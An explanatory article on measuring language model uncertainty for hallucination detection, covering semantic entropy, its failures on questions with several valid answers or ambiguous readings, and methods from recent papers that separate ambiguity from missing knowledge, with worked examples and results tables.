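A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the entropy of those probabilities is the next-token entropy. Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) explain in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* that methods for classifiers don't carry over directly because the model produces a new distribution at every step and the number of possible answers is practically unlimited.

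Shannon's requirement about successive choices gives a way to combine the steps. The entropy of a whole answer is the sum of its next-token entropies, averaged over the answers the model might write:

H(answer) = Σₜ average of H(token t, given the tokens before it)

The total entropy of a language model's answer includes uncertainty about wording. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France replies "Paris" half the time and "The capital is Paris" the other half. The whole answer has an entropy of 1 bit, although the model never names another city. Averaging the entropy over tokens instead of adding it up can hide doubt about the facts. If an answer has twenty tokens and the model is unsure only about the one that gives a date, 1 bit of entropy at that token becomes an average of 0.05 bits per token.

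Semantic entropy deals with the wording problem by using meanings as labels. Farquhar and colleagues applied it to hallucinations, which are fluent but false or unsupported statements, in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Nature, 2024). *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (Walha, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) summarises the method, which samples several answers to the same question and uses a second model to group those that mean the same thing. In practice, two answers belong together if each implies the other. Each group counts as a label, and its share of the answers serves as its probability.

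Here are ten invented answers to the question "What is the capital of Australia?":

| Answer as written | Times sampled | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 3 | Canberra |
| It's Canberra | 2 | Canberra |
| The capital is Canberra | 1 | Canberra |
| Sydney | 2 | Sydney |
| It's Sydney | 1 | Sydney |
| Melbourne | 1 | Melbourne |

If each wording counts as a separate label, the entropy is 2.45 bits. Grouping the wordings by meaning gives shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, for a semantic entropy of 1.30 bits. The other 1.15 bits come from the choice of wording.

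Ten answers are a small sample, so the estimate is too low on average, as it is with a few human votes. With three meanings, the shortfall is about 0.14 bits. The grouping also treats any two answers as either equivalent or completely different. Walha and colleagues give the example of temperatures described as "extremely high", "somewhat high" and "moderate", which are neither.

Suppose the question is "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?" and the model answers "heat" four times, "fuel" three times and "oxygen" three times. The semantic entropy is 1.57 bits, higher than for the question about the capital of Australia. But all ten answers are correct, while four of the ten answers about Australia were wrong.

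### Why entropy works when only one answer is valid

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, studied how far this problem undermines entropy. They measure a model's ignorance by the divergence KL(p*‖p), the extra log loss from using the model's distribution over meanings, p, instead of the true one, p*. They call this epistemic uncertainty, though it measures how wrong the model's probabilities are, so computing it requires p*.

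When only one answer is valid, p* puts all its probability on that answer, so the divergence is −log of the probability the model gives it. Tomov and colleagues prove that entropy must be informative in this case.

The proof for high entropy uses the fact that a spread-out distribution can't give any answer a high probability. With five possible answers, an entropy of at least 1.77 bits means that no answer has a probability above 0.6. The right answer therefore has a probability of at most 0.6, so the divergence is at least −log 0.6, or 0.74 bits.

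Low entropy gives a weaker guarantee. If the entropy is at most 0.47 bits, one answer must have a probability of at least 0.9. If that answer is right, the divergence is at most 0.15 bits. If it is wrong, the right answer has a probability of at most 0.1, and the divergence is at least 3.32 bits. Mistakes this costly can't be common in a model whose average loss is small:

share of low-entropy answers that are wrong ≤ average loss / (3.32 × share of answers with low entropy)

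If a model has an average loss of 0.5 bits and low entropy on 80% of questions, at most 19% of its low-entropy answers can be wrong. If it has an average loss of 2 bits and low entropy on 60% of questions, the bound is just above 100%, which guarantees nothing. The theorem therefore explains why entropy works for models that already do well on the questions being asked, but it doesn't help someone who doesn't know how well the model does.

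The same reasoning applies to ensembles. Mutual information, the part of predictive entropy that comes from disagreement between models, can't exceed the total, so high mutual information also implies a large divergence when only one answer is valid.

### What happens when several answers are valid

When a question has several valid answers, p* can be any distribution, and the bounds no longer hold. For any prediction over K answers, p* might equal the prediction, which makes the divergence zero. Or p* might put all its probability on the answer with the lowest predicted probability. That predicted probability is at most 1/K, so the divergence is at least log K.

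Tomov and colleagues used English Wikipedia to estimate the true answer distributions for real questions. For each question, they looked for passages that contained both its keywords and one of its accepted answers, used a second model to check that the passage stated the fact, and counted the matches. For the fire triangle question, the estimated shares were 0.35 for heat, 0.36 for fuel and 0.29 for oxygen. They did this for 468 questions from the MAQA dataset and 2,553 from AmbigQA.

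The fire triangle shows how entropy can go from a good guide to a misleading one:

| Prediction (heat, fuel, oxygen) | Entropy (bits) | Divergence from the Wikipedia shares (bits) | Divergence if only "oxygen" were right (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | 1.57 | 0.01 | 1.74 |
| (0.01, 0.01, 0.98) | 0.16 | 3.15 | 0.03 |

The prediction with higher entropy is much better when judged against the Wikipedia shares, though it would be the worse one if "oxygen" were the only right answer.

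Tomov and colleagues tested three language models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, each before and after training to follow instructions. They measured how often a score ranks a question with a larger divergence above one with a smaller divergence, so 0.5 is again no better than chance and 1 is perfect. For comparison, they used TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions that they treated as having one valid answer each.

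| Score | TriviaQA | MAQA | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Mutual information of three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |
| Small network trained on the model's internal activations | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |

The decline was larger when the true distribution had higher entropy. On the most ambiguous questions, many scores ranked the model's predictions in the wrong order more often than the right one, as entropy does for the two fire-triangle predictions.

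These results depend on treating Wikipedia shares as the truth. For the question asking for one princess in *Frozen*, Elsa has a share of 0.67 and Anna 0.33, because more passages match Elsa. A model that always answers "Elsa" is never wrong, but it diverges greatly from those shares. Tomov and colleagues argue that an ideal model would reproduce the frequencies in its training data, but acknowledge that nobody has shown that language models do so, even with unlimited data. Counts from two other large text collections mostly gave similar shares, so the choice of Wikipedia matters less than the decision to treat text frequencies as the truth. Entropy was a poor guide to how closely the models matched these frequencies, which is different from whether they gave a valid answer.

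### Adding an ambiguity signal

Staliūnaitė and colleagues kept the more familiar target of predicting whether the model's answer is wrong, and counted any of the listed answers to an ambiguous question as correct. They used AmbigQA, TriviaQA and a small set of yes/no questions with conflicting evidence. They tested five models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B, a version of each trained to give more varied answers, and a model trained to deal with ambiguous questions.

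Their main measure was the prediction rejection ratio, which summarises selective prediction. It compares the area under the curve of answer quality, as one withholds the most uncertain answers first, with the areas for a random and a perfect order:

ratio = (area for the score − area for random order) / (area for perfect order − area for random order)

A random order scores 0, a perfect order scores 1, and an order worse than random scores below 0. The ten predictions used earlier to explain risk-coverage curves would score about 0.42.

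Staliūnaitė and colleagues trained a small network to predict errors from uncertainty scores. They then trained a separate classifier to estimate the probability a that a question is ambiguous, and used it to blend two specialised error predictors:

blended score = (1 − a) × score from the predictor for clear questions + a × score from the predictor for ambiguous questions

These are the prediction rejection ratios for Qwen3-14B:

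| Uncertainty scores used | Questions | No ambiguity signal | Estimated ambiguity | Ambiguity labels from the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | AmbigQA | 0.421 | 0.513 | 0.471 |
| Semantic entropy | TriviaQA | 0.641 | 0.759 | 0.673 |
| All scores combined | AmbigQA | 0.555 | 0.571 | 0.575 |
| All scores combined | TriviaQA | 0.787 | 0.795 | 0.788 |

Semantic entropy improved more with the ambiguity classifier's estimates than with the labels the classifier was trained to reproduce. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a probability carries more useful information than a yes-or-no label. Alternatively, because the classifier takes uncertainty scores as input, its output may pass on information about errors that semantic entropy lacks. That would also explain why the gain nearly disappeared when the error predictor already had all the scores. The benefit of knowing that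 a question is ambiguous is therefore probably smaller than the gain from 0.421 to 0.513.

The question "How many levels are there in Pac-Man?" has two valid answers: 256, the total number, and 21, the number before the difficulty stops increasing. An error predictor based on semantic entropy estimated a 73.8% chance of error. Adjusting this score for estimated ambiguity lowered it to 0.0%, as intended. The adjusted score was 1.2% for a question with one answer, the number of lines in a sonnet. However, the ambiguity classifier barely separated the two questions, with probabilities of 0.53 for Pac-Man and 0.44 for the sonnet. Its AUROC for detecting ambiguity was about 0.7 on AmbigQA and 0.62 on TriviaQA.

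The size of the gains is uncertain for other reasons too. Staliūnaitė and colleagues chose the settings for their AmbigQA and TriviaQA predictors on the same questions they used to report results, which they acknowledge may make the scores optimistic. It was also difficult to decide which answers were wrong. A small, two-billion-parameter judge model marked 53% of Qwen3-14B's AmbigQA answers correct, while AlignScore, the stricter automatic grader used for the ratios in the table, marked 33% correct. For example, AlignScore rejected "2001" when the reference answer was "2001 fiscal year".

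The TriviaQA labels are doubtful too. The paper reports that about 16% of TriviaQA questions are ambiguous, but its accuracy figures for clear, ambiguous and all questions imply that nearly half of the test questions were labelled ambiguous. If many of them really are ambiguous, TriviaQA is a less clean comparison than Tomov and colleagues assumed.

In this study, as in the tests on image classifiers, a score based on top probability beat entropy. This score, one minus the probability of the most likely sampled answer, had a ratio of 0.483 on AmbigQA and 0.738 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.421 and 0.641 for semantic entropy. Tomov and colleagues found the reverse for most of the models they tested, so neither score is always better.

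### Unclear questions and a single reading

A question can have several valid answers because it is clear but has more than one right answer, like the fire-triangle question with its three, or because it is unclear and each reading has its own answer, like the Pac-Man question. To separate these cases, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, built 539 sets of three related questions by having GPT-5 rewrite MAQA questions and people check the results. One question in each set has a single answer, one accepts any of several answers, and one leaves out information needed to answer it. For example, they turned a question about the two main factions in the English Civil War into a request to name one of them.

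They tested 16 uncertainty scores on five models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1. These are average prediction rejection ratios:

| Score | One valid answer | Several valid answers | Clear and underspecified questions mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |
| Mean next-token entropy | 0.593 | 0.405 | 0.445 |
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 |

All 16 scores did worse in both harder settings, but for opposite reasons. With several valid answers, uncertainty was too high for correct responses. If a model is asked to name a desert animal and divides its probability equally among four such animals, each answer has a surprise of 2 bits, even though all four are correct.

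Uncertainty was too low on underspecified questions. The models rarely asked what the user meant and usually answered one reading consistently. Goloburda and colleagues counted these answers as wrong because the only correct response was to ask for clarification. Uncertainty was lower for these answers than for wrong answers to clear questions, though not necessarily lower than for clear questions in general. Entropy would therefore flag few of these questions, even though the models had no way to answer them reliably.

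What the model has learned may explain some of this. Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, use the question "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. A model that has learned about only one film may give the same name every time, with an entropy of zero, while a model that has learned about both and divides its answers equally has an entropy of 1 bit. The model that has learned more has the higher entropy, the opposite of what we would expect if higher entropy meant less knowledge. Tang and colleagues found that larger, more capable models could give more of the valid answers to ambiguous questions.

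Ignorance can't be the whole explanation, though. Tang and colleagues also cite Su and Cardie (2026), who found that models often identify a question as ambiguous when asked directly but still answer it without comment in ordinary use. Low entropy may then come from a tendency to choose one reading.

Yang and colleagues (2025), who created the original MAQA questions to test uncertainty scores on questions with several answers, seem to contradict the decline that Tomov and colleagues measured. According to Staliūnaitė and colleagues, Yang's team found that multiple answers badly degraded some scores, including the model's stated confidence, but that entropy and response consistency remained robust.

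The difference probably comes from the task. Tomov and colleagues point out that Yang and colleagues asked models to list every valid answer at once. A model that knows the fire triangle can then give the same three answers each time, apart from their order. Having several valid answers no longer makes its responses differ, so variation between lists is more likely to reflect missing knowledge.

Whether low entropy is a good sign also depends on how the test grades answers. A model that always answers "oxygen" has entropy close to zero. It is always right if the test accepts any one component, which is how Goloburda and colleagues grade such questions. It is badly wrong if the test compares its probabilities with the Wikipedia shares, and its answer is incomplete if the test requires all the components.

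### Confident false answers

Sampling can't reveal a mistake that the model repeats every time. If all ten answers to the question about Australia's capital were "Sydney", the semantic entropy estimated from them would be zero. This can happen even when the model gives some probability to the correct answer. If it gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.8 and "Canberra" 0.2, the entropy is 0.72 bits, but all ten samples would be "Sydney" about 11% of the time.

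Simhi and colleagues argue in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) that language models can hallucinate with certainty despite knowing the answer. Both common readings of entropy fail in such a case, because low entropy doesn't mean that the answer is right, and the model isn't ignorant of the right answer either. Kang and colleagues cite research that models tend to produce plausible falsehoods when they are uncertain. Entropy can catch these mistakes, so its value as a warning depends on how common each kind of mistake is for a particular model and set of questions.

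One possible remedy is to use information that the probabilities leave out. Semantic energy, proposed by Ma and colleagues in 2025, uses the model's raw scores (logits) before softmax removes their overall level. It is meant for cases in which the model repeats the same wrong answer and the entropy is therefore zero. In the tests by Staliūnaitė and colleagues with Qwen3-14B, it did better than semantic entropy on TriviaQA (a prediction rejection ratio of 0.754 against 0.641) but slightly worse on AmbigQA (0.392 against 0.421).

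### Separating an unclear question from missing knowledge

Hou and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to separate ambiguity from ignorance without training an ensemble of language models. As Walha and colleagues describe it, one model writes several clarified versions of the question, and the model under test answers each version several times. The total entropy then splits as it does for an ensemble, with clarifications in place of ensemble members:

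total entropy = average entropy within each clarification + mutual information between answers and clarifications

Disagreement between ensemble members is supposed to show a lack of knowledge, whereas disagreement between a model's answers under different clarifications is supposed to show that the question is ambiguous. The entropy that remains after clarification is attributed to lack of knowledge.

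For example, "Who has won the most World Series championships in baseball?" might refer to a team or a player. If the two clarifications are equally likely and the model always answers "the New York Yankees" to the first and "Yogi Berra" to the second, the total entropy is 1 bit, all of which counts as ambiguity. If the model instead splits its answers equally between two teams for the first and between two players for the second, the total is 2 bits, of which one counts as ambiguity and the other as lack of knowledge.

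This interpretation is wrong for a clear question with several valid answers. The fire-triangle question has only one reading, so clarifying it changes nothing. The method would therefore count the 1.57 bits of entropy in the ten correct answers as lack of knowledge.

Walha and colleagues kept the clarifications but replaced the grouping by meaning with a measure of similarity. Their spectral method converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then builds a matrix of the similarities between every pair. It divides the matrix by the number of answers and computes the entropy of the resulting eigenvalues, which are never negative and sum to 1. For two answers with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. Unrelated answers (s = 0) have an entropy of 1 bit, and identical ones (s = 1) have none. Answers with a similarity of 0.8 have an entropy of 0.47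 bits, whereas semantic entropy counts them as either the same or different.

They tested the method on 200 AmbigQA questions. Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Interpretations*, later retested both methods on other models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5. These are AUROCs for telling ambiguous questions from clear ones:

| Method | Phi-4 | Llama 4 Maverick | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
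|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.53 | 0.46 | Not tested |
| Answers to clarifications, grouped by meaning | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Answers to clarifications, spectral method | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Semantic entropy barely detected ambiguity, so the clarifications clearly helped. The spectral method scored highest, about 0.86, on a set of artificial instructions. On the real questions, it clearly outperformed grouping only with Phi-4. In the wider retest by Nahum and colleagues, which also covered questions about images and requests for database queries, both methods scored between 0.54 and 0.72.

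The spectral method's total uncertainty also predicted wrong answers well on TriviaQA, with AUROCs of 0.92 for Phi-4 and 0.85 for Llama 4 Maverick, compared with 0.85 and 0.72 for semantic entropy. But Walha and colleagues evaluated only the ambiguity part and the total. They didn't test whether the remaining part measures lack of knowledge, so they haven't shown that the method can isolate it. The method also takes a lot of computation, as it can require 100 answers to a single question.

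Nahum and colleagues object that the ambiguity part depends on the answering model's knowledge. A model that has information about only one *Jungle Book* film may give the same name for both clarifications, so the estimate misses the ambiguity. Conversely, if two clarifications have the same meaning but lead to different guesses, the method finds ambiguity where there is none.

They found signs of both problems. When they kept the clarifications fixed and changed only the model that answered them, the AUROC for ambiguity on AmbigQA changed by up to 0.04. The estimates of ambiguity and ignorance were also correlated, in some cases at about 0.5. Nahum and colleagues say the two should be independent, but some correlation could be real. Staliūnaitė and colleagues found that models were less accurate on ambiguous AmbigQA questions even though the graders accepted any of the listed answers.

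Their alternative measures ambiguity without using answers. A language model writes clarifications of the question, groups those with the same meaning and estimates how likely each reading is. The entropy of the readings measures the ambiguity. Averaged over three collections, the new method's AUROC was 0.63, compared with 0.61 for the better of the two answer-based methods. On AmbigQA with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the new method and the grouping method both scored 0.72. The main gain was that the new method used 4 to 26 times fewer output tokens. It doesn't estimate lack of knowledge, and it still depends on a model to generate the possible readings. It also doesn't cover clear questions with several valid answers.

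Tang and colleagues argue that the right response depends on which readings the model can answer. They prompt a model to list all plausible answers to a question, write a clarified question for each one, and answer those clarified questions. They keep an answer only if the model reliably gives it again. If no answer remains, the model should decline to answer. If one remains, it should give that answer, and if several remain, it should ask the user what they meant.

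This method recovered the set of valid answers known to the model better than the alternatives in 7 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. Most existing ambiguity scores in the comparison were close to chance at detecting whether the model knew more than one valid answer. But a model that believes Sydney is the capital of Australia would return to "Sydney" every time, so the false answer would pass the check. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that such errors are generally difficult to distinguish from knowledge without access to a model's internals.
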